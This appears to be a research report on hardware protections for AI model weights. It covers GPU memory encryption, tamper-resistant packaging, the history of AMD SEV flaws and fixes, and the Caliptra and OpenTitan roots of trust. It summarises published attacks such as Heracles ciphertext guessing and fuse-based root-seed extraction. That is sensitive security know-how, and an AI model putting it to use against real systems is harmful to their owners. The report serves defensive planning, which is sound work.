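The H100 keeps the weights unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia considers safe from interposers. The equipment in TEE.fail would not work on this memory, because it fits between an ordinary memory module and its slot. High-bandwidth memory has no slot, and each stack connects to the processor through more than a thousand tiny data wires inside a sealed package.

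Nvidia's Blackwell B200 probably leaves its high-bandwidth memory unencrypted, as the H100 does, although Nvidia does not say so outright. Verma and Drean state that this memory is unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes mention encryption between the GPU and its memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory sits outside the package. One sentence in Nvidia's white paper mentions keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean that all GPU memory is encrypted, but it may equally refer to the RTX PRO 6000 or be loosely worded.

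It is unclear from public descriptions whether Rubin encrypts its high-bandwidth memory. VentureBeat reported that Rubin encrypts every bus, which could include the wires between a GPU and its memory, but the outlet named only the GPUs, CPUs and NVLink. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes encryption of data travelling between the GPUs and CPUs. On its product page, Nvidia promises to protect GPU memory, but access controls can do that without encryption, as they already do on the H100. Until Nvidia states that Rubin encrypts its high-bandwidth memory, a developer should plan as though it does not.

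There is a good engineering reason to leave out memory encryption. According to VentureBeat, a Rubin GPU has about 22 TB per second of bandwidth to its high-bandwidth memory and 3.6 TB per second over NVLink, so encrypting the memory would take about six times as much capacity as encrypting NVLink. The circuits would take up area and power on a chip that is short of both. If the design also had to hide repeated data and detect tampering, it would need room in memory for counters and checksums. Deterministic encryption would avoid that overhead, and it would protect weights better than it protects a signing key because weights are written once and then only read.

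Encrypted memory would still leave the weights exposed in the compute cores, which work on unencrypted data. To read them there, an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory and a chip that still works after its package is opened. Nvidia blocks some easier attacks. According to its white paper, confidential mode disables the debugging port that engineers use to inspect a chip's internal state, and restricts the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health.

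The published attacks have bypassed the package. TEE.fail did not require a GPU in the attacker's own server. In 2026, Gu and colleagues studied the traffic between the CPU and GPU. Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP demonstrated the same year, works through software alone, according to Tom's Hardware. The lack of published attacks on the package is only weak evidence that it is secure, because attackers had easier routes. Better protection for the CPU's memory would therefore make the package a more attractive target.

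### What tamper resistance would add

Small security modules use a shield, sensors and a response circuit to detect intruders and erase their keys. The shield is usually a mesh of fine conducting tracks wrapped around the circuits. A monitor constantly measures the mesh, and drilling through it or peeling it back changes the reading. The sensors detect light, unusual temperatures and irregular voltage, since attackers may chill memory to make its contents last longer or disturb the power supply to make a security check fail. If the monitor or a sensor detects tampering, the response circuit erases the keys.

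The model is one of two secrets that an AI accelerator would need to erase when it detects tampering. Overwriting the roughly 183 GB of memory on a B200 at 8 TB per second would take at least 23 milliseconds, and the chip would have to be working properly. If the memory were encrypted, the response circuit would need to erase only a key of perhaps 32 bytes to make everything in memory immediately useless. Combining memory encryption with tamper response therefore protects the model better than using either alone.

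The other secret is the GPU's identity key, which Nvidia burns permanently into the chip. The key survives without power, so a thief could work on a stolen GPU for months. Someone who recovered it could sign false GPU reports, much as TEE.fail did with Intel reports. Security modules commonly keep their master key in battery-backed memory, so that the alarm still works when the module is unplugged. A GPU would need a similar arrangement, or some other way to make the key unreadable once the package is opened.

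Designers also have to choose how much to enclose. A shield inside the accelerator package would protect the compute cores and high-bandwidth memory but leave the CPU's memory modules as vulnerable to TEE.fail as they are now. An enclosure around the whole server would also keep interposers away from those modules, but its walls would need openings for power, network cables and cooling.

An H100 gives off up to 700 watts, so a shield that added a thermal resistance of just 0.05 °C per watt between the chip and its cooler would make the chip 35 °C hotter (0.05 × 700). The operator would then have to slow the chip down or cool it much harder. The resins and plastic films in small security modules conduct heat badly, so a designer could hardly put them across a GPU's cooling surface. The alternative is to make the metal cold plate part of the barrier, which requires sensors that detect when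 someone lifts it.

**Yield.** The manufacturer would add the shield to a package that already contains the processor and several stacks of costly memory, so each failure at this step would scrap a nearly finished accelerator. A sensor that mistakes vibration during shipping for an attack would erase the keys of a healthy GPU, while a less sensitive one would be easier for a careful attacker to evade. Sealed packages are also harder to examine after a failure, so engineers would take longer to find out why a new design was breaking down.

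**Repair time.** A technician can replace a faulty memory module in an ordinary server within minutes. Opening a tamper-responsive server wipes its keys, so someone trusted has to make the repair, reseal the case, install new keys and attest the machine again. If 20 of an operator's 1,000 servers fail each month and each repair takes a day, the operator loses 20 of 30,000 server-days, or less than 0.1% of its capacity. If each repair takes two weeks, it loses 280 server-days, or 0.9%. Spare machines could cover either loss. Finding enough trusted repair staff at every site would be harder, particularly where the developer does not trust the company that runs the building.

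A server enclosure could still arrive sooner than a shielded package, because a company can build it around accelerators that already exist.

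## Flaws that only a new chip generation could fix

Chipmakers exclude most physical attacks from their security guarantees, but they do promise protection against a hostile hypervisor. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around that protection. Owners can usually install an update within months to fix the flaw. A few flaws, however, were in circuits, permanent boot code or fused keys, which no update can change, so customers had to wait for a new processor. AMD is the best case for measuring that wait, because it has sold five generations of EPYC server processors that support confidential virtual machines.

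| EPYC code name | Launch | Protection that was new |
|---|---|---|
| Naples | June 2017 | SEV encrypts a virtual machine's memory |
| Rome | August 2019 | SEV-ES also encrypts its saved registers |
| Milan | March 2021 | SEV-SNP also checks who owns each page of memory |
| Genoa | November 2022 | 256-bit memory-encryption keys, up from 128 bits, and a new check on firmware |
| Turin | October 2024 | Ciphertext hiding |

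### Registers and page tables

AMD announced SEV (Secure Encrypted Virtualization) in 2016. It gives each virtual machine its own encryption key, which stays in the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the same chip. The hypervisor cannot read the key, but under SEV it still had two ways to reach a customer's data.

Under SEV, the hypervisor could still read a virtual machine's registers, which hold the values a program is working on inside a processor core. A virtual machine pauses whenever it needs something from the hypervisor, and the processor saves its registers to memory until it resumes. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that ordinary virtualization lets the hypervisor read and write this save area. SEV did not change that, so any piece of a secret key that was in a register when the virtual machine paused was exposed. Hetzelt and Buhren published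 an analysis of this and other weaknesses in 2017. SEV-ES (Encrypted State) encrypts the save area with the virtual machine's own key, and the operating system inside must explicitly share whatever the hypervisor needs. According to *undeSErVed trust* (2021), AMD introduced SEV-ES in 2017 and implemented it in 2019 with its Rome processors.

The hypervisor also decided where each page of a virtual machine's memory was physically stored. It could swap one encrypted page for another, or put back an old copy, without breaking the encryption. In the SEVered attack of 2018, the hypervisor requested a file from a web server inside the virtual machine, then redirected the file's address to other pages. The server then sent out the decrypted contents of those pages.

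SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging) uses a table that records which virtual machine owns each physical page and at what address. The processor checks the table as it accesses memory, so a swapped page causes a fault. These checks have to run at hardware speed, and a firmware update could not have added them to Rome.

*undeSErVed trust* describes a related attestation flaw that let the hypervisor rearrange the contents of a virtual machine's starting memory without changing the measurement the customer checks. AMD's fix was again SEV-SNP. Milan, which supports it, was already on sale when the flaw became public in May 2021, so new buyers did not have to wait, but owners of Naples and Rome machines never got it.

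### Ciphertext that the hypervisor could read

AMD's SEV-SNP stopped the hypervisor from changing a virtual machine's memory, but not from reading the encrypted version. Because AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, a hypervisor could see in software the same repeated ciphertexts that TEE.fail reads with a probe on the memory wires. Intel's TDX returns zeros to a hypervisor that tries to read encrypted memory.

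A team led by Yinqian Zhang of the Southern University of Science and Technology demonstrated this in 2021 with the CIPHERLEAKS attack. The processor always saves a virtual machine's registers at the same address, so the hypervisor could pause the machine repeatedly and compile a dictionary of register values and their ciphertexts. AMD responded with firmware for Milan that disguises the registers with a different random value at each save. The fix needs SEV-SNP, which Naples and Rome lack, so AMD could only advise their owners to follow good security practice.

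Li, Wilke and colleagues then showed in *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* that the leak extended beyond the saved registers. The *CVE-2021-46744* (2022) entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, dates the disclosure to 11 May 2022 and lists Naples, Rome and Milan as affected. According to *Cipherfix* (2022), AMD had fixed the register leak in firmware but had not addressed the general one.

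The leak also threatens AI models. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used it to steal the weights of neural networks running inside protected environments. Stored weights reveal little because they do not change, but a CPU running a model keeps writing new intermediate results to memory. On a confidential GPU, most of those results stay in the GPU's own memory, which the host cannot read even in encrypted form.

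These attacks worked only when a program repeated values on its own. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) removed that condition. The hypervisor sends a guess into the virtual machine as ordinary input, such as network data. It then asks the Secure Processor to move pages so that the guess sits at the address where the secret was, which makes the processor encrypt the guess exactly as it encrypted the secret. If the two ciphertexts match, the guess is right. Guessing a random 16-byte block would take about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average. But many programs write a secret one byte at a time into a block whose other bytes the attacker already knows, so 256 guesses are enough to find each byte. The researchers recovered a 16-character password in about 6.5 seconds.

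They traced the attack to three design choices, and stopping any one of them would defeat it:

- **Moving pages.** Firmware can restrict the hypervisor's requests. AMD published this option in May 2025, four months after the researchers reported the attack. It costs cloud companies some freedom to rearrange memory, and the researchers could not tell whether it also covers a separate engine that moves pages.
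- **Reading ciphertext.** The processor has to check the hypervisor's reads as well as its writes, which requires new hardware.
- **Repeating ciphertext.** The memory controller would have to create and store a fresh random value for each write. Schlüter and colleagues estimate that this would at least halve its performance.

AMD chose to block the reads with ciphertext hiding, which gives the hypervisor a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data. According to AMD's *SNPeek* (2026), the company introduced this feature on Zen 5 processors. Turin is the server version of Zen 5.

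### Permanent boot code and fused keys

The AMD Secure Processor's root of trust includes boot code that AMD builds permanently into the silicon, so any mistake in it remains for the life of the chip.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, exploited such a mistake in Milan. On other generations they examined, the chip checks the firmware after decrypting it. Milan's boot code checks only the encrypted version, so an attacker who tampers with the decryption key can pass the check and still change what the chip runs. A wrong key normally produces garbage, but the attacker can try keys until the first four bytes form an instruction that jumps to the attacker's code, which takes about 2³² tries and a few minutes. The attacker puts that code in the chip's memory beforehand by supplying a faulty firmware image, which the boot code loads and rejects but does not wipe.

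AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in November 2021 without technical details. It could not change the boot code, so it relied on the way the chip makes its signing keys. Each Milan chip has a secret root seed in its fuses. The boot code hashes the seed repeatedly, and each step leads to an older firmware version:

S(i − 1) = Hash(S(i)), starting from S(255) = root seed

Firmware of version i receives S(i), from which it can derive the keys of older versions but not newer ones. AMD raised the version number in its repaired firmware. An attacker could still load the old firmware and take it over, but could sign reports only as the old version, which a careful customer would reject.

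That defense lasted until Shen and Qin recovered the root seed in 2026. The chip blocks software from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back. The attacker burns one bit, restarts the machine and checks whether its signing key has changed. If the key has changed, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for each bit reveals the whole seed in at most 256 restarts. Shen and Qin also found a quicker method, burning in the fingerprint of their own public key so that the chip accepts their firmware as version 255. Both methods let the attacker sign a valid report for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released.

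Shen and Qin reported the seed extraction to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that no action was needed, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is a weak defense, because the older flaw remains exploitable on every Milan chip and the extraction defeats the measure that had contained it. Genoa and Turin also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the entry point the researchers used.

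The voltage-glitching attack that Buhren, Jacob and colleagues published in 2021 reached the same secrets by disturbing the power supply during the boot code's signature check. It worked on the Zen 1 to Zen 3 designs, including Naples, Rome and Milan. An update cannot change the code under attack. Nobody has published the same result for Genoa or Turin, but that does not show they resist the attack.

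Nvidia had a similar failure in 2018 with the Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch console. The recovery mode in its permanent boot code accepted too much data over USB, so a person holding the console could overwrite the chip's working memory and run any software. Neither company could repair the consoles already sold. Nintendo began selling corrected consoles within months, because Nvidia had included spare fuses that let the factory patch the boot code. A revised chip followed in 2019.

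### How long buyers waited

| Flaw | Public by | First chip with a fix | On sale | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor reads registers | April 2017 | Rome | August 2019 | 28 months |
| Hypervisor remaps memory | April 2018 | Milan | March 2021 | 35 months |
| Hypervisor reads ciphertext in general memory | May 2022 | Turin | October 2024 | 29 months |
| Milan's boot code accepts altered firmware | November 2021 | Genoa | November 2022 | 12 months |
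| Tegra X1's boot code accepts too much data | April 2018 | Tegra X1+ | August 2019 | 16 months |

The three waits for a new memory protection were between two and three years, measured from publication of the flaw. The actual lead times were probably longer, since a chipmaker often learns of a flaw before the public does. Twelve months is too short to design a server processor, so AMD must have decided on Genoa's extra firmware check well before it disclosed Milan's flaw. The wait for ciphertext hiding was 38 months if counted from CIPHERLEAKS in August 2021 instead of the broader disclosure in May 2022.

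Software and cloud support for SEV-SNP arrived years after the new chips did. Many cloud companies use KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel. Phoronix's *Initial AMD SEV-SNP KVM Guest VM Support Merged Into Linux 6.11* reported that KVM's support for SEV-SNP had reached the main version of Linux. This happened in July 2024, 40 months after Milan went on sale, and until then AMD maintained the code separately. Google Cloud made SEV-SNP generally available in June 2024, more than six years after SEVered. In February 2026, nearly five years after Milan, Rakeshginjupalli (2026), in *DCasv6 and ECasv6 confidential VMs in Azure Government Cloud*, announced the first machines with SEV-SNP in Microsoft's cloud for US government agencies.

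Ciphertext hiding has followed a similar course, but faster. Schlüter and colleagues tried to enable it on a Zen 5 processor that reported support for it, but the startup failed, which they attributed to missing firmware or hardware support. Bonzini (2025), who maintains KVM, accepted the code for Linux 6.18 on 30 September 2025, almost a year after Turin's launch. The operator has to turn the feature on, but Asad and colleagues note that a virtual machine can refuse to run without it.

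### What an update can repair

In early 2025 Google researchers disclosed that AMD's processors used a weak hash to check the signature on microcode, which let a host administrator load forged microcode and undermine SEV-SNP. AMD repaired this flaw even on Naples, although it sounds as serious as the flaws in Milan's boot code. The updates were dated 13 December 2024, about seven weeks before the disclosure. According to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*, an operating system could deliver the corrected microcode, but attestation also needed an update to the server's startup firmware. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* later reported that the weakness extended to Turin.

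AMD has fixed several other serious attacks in the same way. StackWarp let a hypervisor corrupt a program's record of where to return after each step. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* dates the first microcode fixes to July 2025, half a year before the researchers published. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* reports that AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and had patches for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 by April 2026. AMD even used a firmware check at startup against BadRAM, a physical attack in which altered memory modules report twice their real capacity, although Battering RAM later got around the check.

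CacheWarp, published in November 2023, let the hypervisor discard changes that the processor had cached but not yet written to memory. The virtual machine then carried on with old data and might, for example, accept a failed login. AMD issued microcode for Milan but left Naples and Rome unpatched, on the grounds that it had never promised memory integrity under SEV or SEV-ES. Genoa was not affected.

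Whether an update can help depends mostly on where the fault is. A chipmaker can replace whatever the chip loads at startup, including microcode and most of the security processor's firmware, and can restrict the requests a hypervisor may make. It cannot replace permanent boot code, change a fused key that has leaked, or add a check to every memory access if the chip lacks the circuits for it. The memory encryption method is also fixed in the hardware, which is why Intel and AMD have no complete repair for TEE.fail.

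Chipmakers can sometimes work around these limits. AMD could disguise saved registers on Milan because the chips already had the circuits for SEV-SNP, and its versioned keys kept the boot-code flaw contained for more than four years. Such workarounds carry risks, however. The versioned keys, for example, were only as safe as a secret in the fuses.

Updates can also reduce performance. Google warned in March 2025 that a security fix might slow its SEV-SNP machines, by an amount that depended on the workload. Customers benefit only once the cloud company has installed the update. They can check that it has, because AMD raises the version number that appears in attestation reports.

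### Servers bought before the fix

A new chip protects only the machines that contain it. Large cloud companies typically write off servers over five or six years. Suppose a company keeps each server for six years, replaces an equal share every month, and has bought only Turin machines since October 2024. After 26 months, in December 2026, 26/72 of its fleet (36%) would have ciphertext hiding. It would replace the last older server in October 2030, more than eight years after the flaw became public. Of that delay, 29 months would come from waiting for the new chip and 72 from replacing the fleet.

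AI developers are in a better position because their fleets are growing quickly. If a developer doubled its number of servers every year and retired none, at most 22% of them would predate Turin in December 2026. A developer can also refuse to release keys to older machines, and Shen and Qin's attack is a strong reason to refuse every Milan processor. The certificates behind AMD's attestation reports show which family a chip belongs to, so the developer's key server can enforce this rule.

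Operators usually buy a GPU server's CPUs and GPUs together. Microsoft runs its confidential H100 service on fourth-generation EPYC (Genoa) processors, which have the improved firmware check but not ciphertext hiding. Turin fits the same socket as Genoa, so an operator could in principle swap the CPUs and keep the GPUs, but it would have to update the startup firmware and validate the servers again. Milan uses an older socket, so replacing it also means replacing the motherboard.

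Buying the new chip does not guarantee the new protection either. Google's preview of confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000, which opened in June 2026, runs on Turin, one of AMD's newest server processors. But its release notes list the protection as SEV, which AMD first sold in 2017, rather than SEV-SNP, which ciphertext hiding requires.

### Nvidia's GPUs so far

No published flaw in the confidential mode of Nvidia's GPUs has needed new silicon to fix. The weaknesses that Gu and colleagues found in the H100, such as readable metadata on management commands, concern messages between the driver and the GPU's firmware, and Nvidia can update both. Blackwell did need new circuits to encrypt NVLink at high speed, but these circuits removed a limit on performance and scale that Nvidia had acknowledged.

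The clean record is only modestly reassuring. The H100 has the same kinds of permanent parts that failed in AMD's chips, including an identity key in fuses and a root of trust on the die. Shen and Qin extracted Milan's root seed about five years after that processor went on sale, and the H100 has been shipping for about four. Attackers can also go through the CPU. According to Gu and colleagues, compromising the confidential virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. A developer with confidential GPUs therefore has to wait for CPU fixes as well.

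Nvidia's closed firmware also makes flaws harder to find. AMD published part of its Secure Processor firmware in 2023, and Shen and Qin report that the researcher Tom Dohrmann then found several flaws in it, including typing errors and missing input checks. AMD could still fix those with an update. Mistakes in boot code are cheapest to fix before tapeout, which is one argument for open root-of-trust designs such as Caliptra and OpenTitan.

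## Caliptra and OpenTitan: open designs for the root of trust

Chipmakers usually design their own roots of trust and keep most of the details secret. In October 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that any company can inspect and build into its own chips. Google had announced OpenTitan, an open design for a separate security chip, in 2019. By late 2026, Chromebooks containing OpenTitan were on sale. One maker of server-management chips offered Caliptra as an option, but no public evidence confirmed that any GPU contained Caliptra.

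### Why competitors wanted to share a design

A cloud company's servers contain CPUs, GPUs, network cards and storage drives from many manufacturers. Each component has firmware that an attacker might replace, and each manufacturer had its own way of checking that firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-center hardware designs, said at Caliptra's launch that cloud companies had dealt with these differences by adding a separate root of trust to the motherboard.

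CHIPS Alliance (2024), which hosts Caliptra's code and specification, explains that the root of trust goes inside the processor because a separate chip has to inspect firmware as it crosses the board, where someone with reasonable skill can attach an interposer. Confidential computing increased the need for this, because each chip that handles unencrypted data has to attest to its own state.

According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an analyst's account based partly on conversations with engineers at the launch, Microsoft and Google wanted different roots of trust in their suppliers' chips. AMD, which would have had to satisfy both, brought them together. SemiAnalysis expected both companies to require Caliptra in every processor, network chip and storage controller they buy.

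The founders also wanted customers to be able to check the design. A customer who relies on attestation has to trust the code that signs the report, and if the design is closed, only the manufacturer and its chosen reviewers can examine that code. Russinovich, Microsoft's cloud technology chief, argued at the launch that customers needed more transparency as computing moved to more exposed locations. Caliptra's developers publish the circuit description, firmware, tests and test results. Anyone can use them for free, but the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

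### How Caliptra proves what a chip is running

Caliptra is a small computer inside a larger chip, with its own processor, memory and encryption circuits. CHIPS Alliance puts its size at about a quarter of a square millimeter, which is roughly 0.03% of an 800-square-millimeter accelerator. It follows an industry standard called DICE, in which each stage of startup gets a key that depends on the code that stage runs:

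1. At the factory, the chipmaker burns a random seed into the chip's fuses in scrambled form. When the chip powers on, Caliptra's circuits unscramble the seed, derive the first identity from it and erase the result. No software ever sees this device secret.
2. The first identity is a key pair that lasts for the life of the chip. The chipmaker signs a certificate for its public half at the factory.
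3. A second key pair depends on the device secret and on random values that the buyer can burn in after delivery. The first identity signs a certificate for the second.
4. Caliptra's permanent boot code checks that its firmware carries signatures from both the chipmaker and the chip's owner. It then hashes the first piece of firmware and derives a new secret and key pair from the result. The new certificate includes the hash.
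5. That first piece of firmware does the same for Caliptra's main firmware. It passes on the new secret and withholds its own.
6. The rest of the chip starts up in a similar sequence. Each stage hashes the next piece of firmware and gives the hash to Caliptra before running it.
7. On request, Caliptra signs a report of all these measurements, which the customer checks much as it would an H100's report.

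Steps 4 and 5 use a keyed hash:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next code)

Step 4 also mixes in the chip's security settings, such as whether its debugging port is open. If an attacker changes one byte of Caliptra's firmware, the next secret changes, and the chip gets a different key with a certificate that shows the altered hash. The hash is one-way, so firmware at a later stage can't work out the secrets of an earlier one.

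AMD's Milan processors tie keys to a firmware version number, whereas Caliptra ties them to the code itself. Both schemes start from a secret in the fuses, so an attack like Shen and Qin's would also expose Caliptra's keys if it worked on a chip with Caliptra. The buyer's random values are a partial defense, because a thief who copied the device secret before delivery could not derive the new identity, as long as the buyer registered the genuine chip safely on arrival.

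The chipmaker has to supply the fuses, memory and source of random noise that Caliptra uses, and make sure that the chip's own boot code reports accurate measurements. In the original design, Caliptra records whatever hash the rest of the chip gives it, so compromised boot code could submit the hash of approved firmware and then run something else. Caliptra can hold only eight measurements before its main firmware loads, and a chip that exceeds this limit must turn attestation off until the next full restart. The chip must also signal Caliptra when someone opens the debugging port, so that Caliptra can erase its secrets.

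CHIPS Alliance warns that with Caliptra 1.0, an intruder on the production line could submit their own key for the chipmaker to certify. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of certification requests.

### From version 1.0 to 2.1

| Version | Released | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February or March 2024 | Identity, measurement and signed reports |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Faster signature checks and bug fixes |
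| 2.0 | Between April and July 2025 | Post-quantum signatures, secure boot for the whole chip, firmware recovery |
| 2.1 | October 2025 | Post-quantum key exchange, key management for encrypted storage drives |

Sources differ by a few weeks or months on some Caliptra release dates. CHIPS Alliance's project slides, *Caliptra*, list version 1.0 in February 2024 and 2.0 in April 2025, while the specifications for those versions are dated March 2024 and July 2025. The slides show version 2.1 scheduled for September 2025, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the circuit code for 2.1 on 15 October.

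In version 1, Caliptra kept records, and another part of the chip had to decide whether to run each piece of firmware. In version 2.0's "subsystem" arrangement, Caliptra checks the firmware's authorization itself and works with a second small processor that runs the chipmaker's own control code.

Caliptra's post-quantum features protect against future quantum computers that could break today's elliptic-curve signatures. Designers have to prepare early because chips stay in service for years and their factory identity is permanent. Caliptra 2.0 signs each certificate twice, once with an elliptic-curve method and once with ML-DSA, a newer US government standard. If a customer checks both signatures, an attacker has to break both methods to forge a certificate. Version 2.1 adds ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, so that an attacker who records traffic now can't decrypt it later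 with a quantum computer.

The post-quantum circuits account for 521,368 of the 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete subsystem, or 32%, according to Kelly's (2025) Microsoft presentation, *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*.

### Which chips contain it

CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra as a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, meaning the companies have committed to including it in a future design. SemiAnalysis had reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming for 2024, with AMD soon after. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, refers to "broad adoption" without naming a chip.

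| Chips | Public evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Axiado's server-management security chips | Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option | Confirmed by the maker |
| Google's own chips | Commitment; a 2024 document on Google's security architecture | No model named |
| Microsoft's own chips | Commitment | No model named |
| AMD's server CPUs | Commitment; new root of trust in the 2026 generation, Venice | Unconfirmed |
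| AMD's GPUs | Root of trust in the MI455X | Unconfirmed |
| Nvidia's GPUs | Nvidia helped found the project | Unconfirmed |

Axiado has demonstrated its version with servers that use AMD's Genoa and Turin processors. Its chip manages and protects a server but does not run AI models.

Google (2024) writes that Caliptra helps build trust in the firmware of CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. Google published this about six months after Caliptra 1.0 came out, which is very little time to put a finished design into production chips. The statement may therefore describe Google's plans, or chips that used an earlier version.

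StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* describes an enhanced root of trust with RSA-4K and post-quantum algorithms. The post-quantum algorithms would be consistent with Caliptra 2, but Caliptra signs with elliptic-curve and post-quantum algorithms and does not use RSA, so at least part of Venice's root of trust is probably AMD's own.

In its white paper on the MI455X, AMD describes a root of trust on the GPU but doesn't say whose design it is. AMD also says the MI455X supports a trusted execution environment and can encrypt the links between GPUs. This narrows the gap that elsiejang1 found in early 2026, when only Nvidia's accelerators appeared to offer on-chip confidential computing.

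More chips may contain Caliptra than their makers have announced. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a manufacturer has to pass a trademark audit before it can claim to use Caliptra. But a developer choosing a GPU today can't assume it includes Caliptra.

### OpenTitan's road to the Chromebook

Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a nonprofit that now maintains it, and announced it publicly in November 2019. Its first design, Earl Grey, is a complete chip that sits on a circuit board and checks that a device runs only authorized code. OpenTitan's own timeline gives the main dates:

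- June 2023: RTL freeze, 43 months after the public announcement
- November 2023: tapeout
- February 2025: the manufacturer, Nuvoton, begins production
- March 2026: the first Chromebooks with the chip go on sale, 28 months after tapeout.

Even the last stage took longer than Google expected. In *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), Google forecast that the chip would be in Chromebooks that year and in data centers shortly afterwards. In *OpenTitan shipping in production* (4 March 2026), it announced that Chromebooks were shipping with the chip and said it expected data-center use later in 2026. Google had also begun work on a second generation with more post-quantum features.

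A version of OpenTitan called Darjeeling fits inside a larger chip, as Caliptra does. The chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling. Caliptra's developers are also adapting some of OpenTitan's circuits. OpenTitan has gone further toward mass-market products, while Caliptra is the more direct route to a root of trust inside a data-center GPU.

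### How much time a shared block saves

A chipmaker that adopts Caliptra doesn't have to design and verify its own identity circuits, write the boot code or develop a report format. It can also build on published audits. Caliptra should save the most time for a company that has never built a root of trust, such as a startup or a maker of storage controllers.

The company still has to connect the block to its fuses and startup sequence, protect the keys at the factory, have the result audited and wait for the chip to be made. If a team adopted version 2.1 on its release in October 2025 and taped out nine months later, in July 2026, its first customers would get the chip in May 2027, assuming the same ten months from tapeout to first customers as Nvidia's Rubin. Founding companies could be quicker if they designed around drafts of the specification.

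The root of trust is probably not the slowest part of adding confidential computing to an accelerator. Google's seventh-generation TPU had a root of trust but no confidential mode, and the H100 needed other new circuits that Caliptra does not supply. Caliptra also cannot speed up the operating-system and cloud work that delayed Google's H100 service.

A shared design could save more time for customers, who would need less custom software to check each manufacturer's reports. This benefit has been slow to appear. Four years after Caliptra's launch, the abstract of an Nvidia-related talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference, lists inconsistent attestation across the industry as an open problem.

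### What reviewers have found

In August and September 2023, Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine Caliptra 0.9. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers the permanent boot code and both layers of firmware. The reviewers found 26 vulnerabilities, the most notable in the service that manages identities for other parts of the chip. Caliptra's developers fixed all 26 before the report came out in October, at least four months before version 1.0. This is the best evidence for early outside review, because a chipmaker can fix boot code at that stage without remaking any chips.

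Reviewers have kept finding flaws since then. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the permanent boot code of version 2.1. An attacker who already controlled the chip's management firmware could bypass secure boot during an update, and the attestation report would still show the approved firmware. The flaw was disclosed in August 2026, ten months after the release. Teams that had not yet taped out could correct the boot code, but those that had already made their chips would face the same problem AMD had with Milan.

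The flaw recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* also let unapproved firmware past a check, but it was in Caliptra's updatable firmware, so owners can fix it. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* records a minor flaw in the feature that unlocks debugging.

All three flaws affect functions that Caliptra gained in version 2.0. At the launch, Bryan Kelly of Microsoft told SemiAnalysis that he wanted to keep the design "very clean and lean", because security technologies tend to weaken as companies add features. The larger design gives chipmakers a more complete product, but it also has more code that could contain mistakes.

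Researchers have also tested finished OpenTitan chips. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes work by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, with Google and lowRISC. The institute opened the chips by etching and milling, then tried to extract keys and disrupt the chips' operation with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. The paper's summary mentions vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip but does not list them, so outsiders can't judge from it how well the chip resisted the attacks. Other laboratories can repeat the experiments because the test tools are public.

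If many manufacturers use the same boot code, one mistake can affect all of them at once. Kelly's answer is to concentrate effort on strengthening one design and build other layers of defense around it. Openness also gives attackers the source code, though secrecy did not stop Shen and Qin from breaking Milan. A harder problem is that customers can read Caliptra's design but cannot easily confirm that the factory followed it. Caliptra's specification leaves the security of the physical layout, fuses and noise source to the chipmaker, which supplies them.

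### Weights need other protection

Caliptra can show a developer that a GPU is genuine and started with approved firmware. It does not stop the host from reading the GPU's memory, and CHIPS Alliance does not require it to encrypt data at the speed of a memory bus or network link. Google and Microsoft treat confidential computing as a separate layer of their security designs.

Caliptra's threat model also excludes attackers who open the chip package. It includes attacks from outside the package, such as disturbing the voltage, but the specification strongly recommends countermeasures without requiring them.

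An on-chip root of trust like Caliptra would help against part of TEE.fail, because Caliptra keeps its identity keys in protected storage on the chip, where a probe on main memory can't reach them. It would not protect the other secrets in a confidential virtual machine's memory, or stop an operator from passing on an attestation report from a GPU in another building. The CC Summit abstract lists binding separate components together as an unsolved problem.

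Engineers from Marvell and Altera have presented a proposal for Caliptra to supply the keys for encrypting memory, PCIe links and network traffic (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). Small circuits would carry each key across the chip in encrypted form. The team planned to publish version 1.0 of the specification at the Open Compute Project's summit in October 2026. A GPU designer who adopted the specification would still have to build encryption engines fast enough for high-bandwidth memory.

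## What AI developers have asked chipmakers to build

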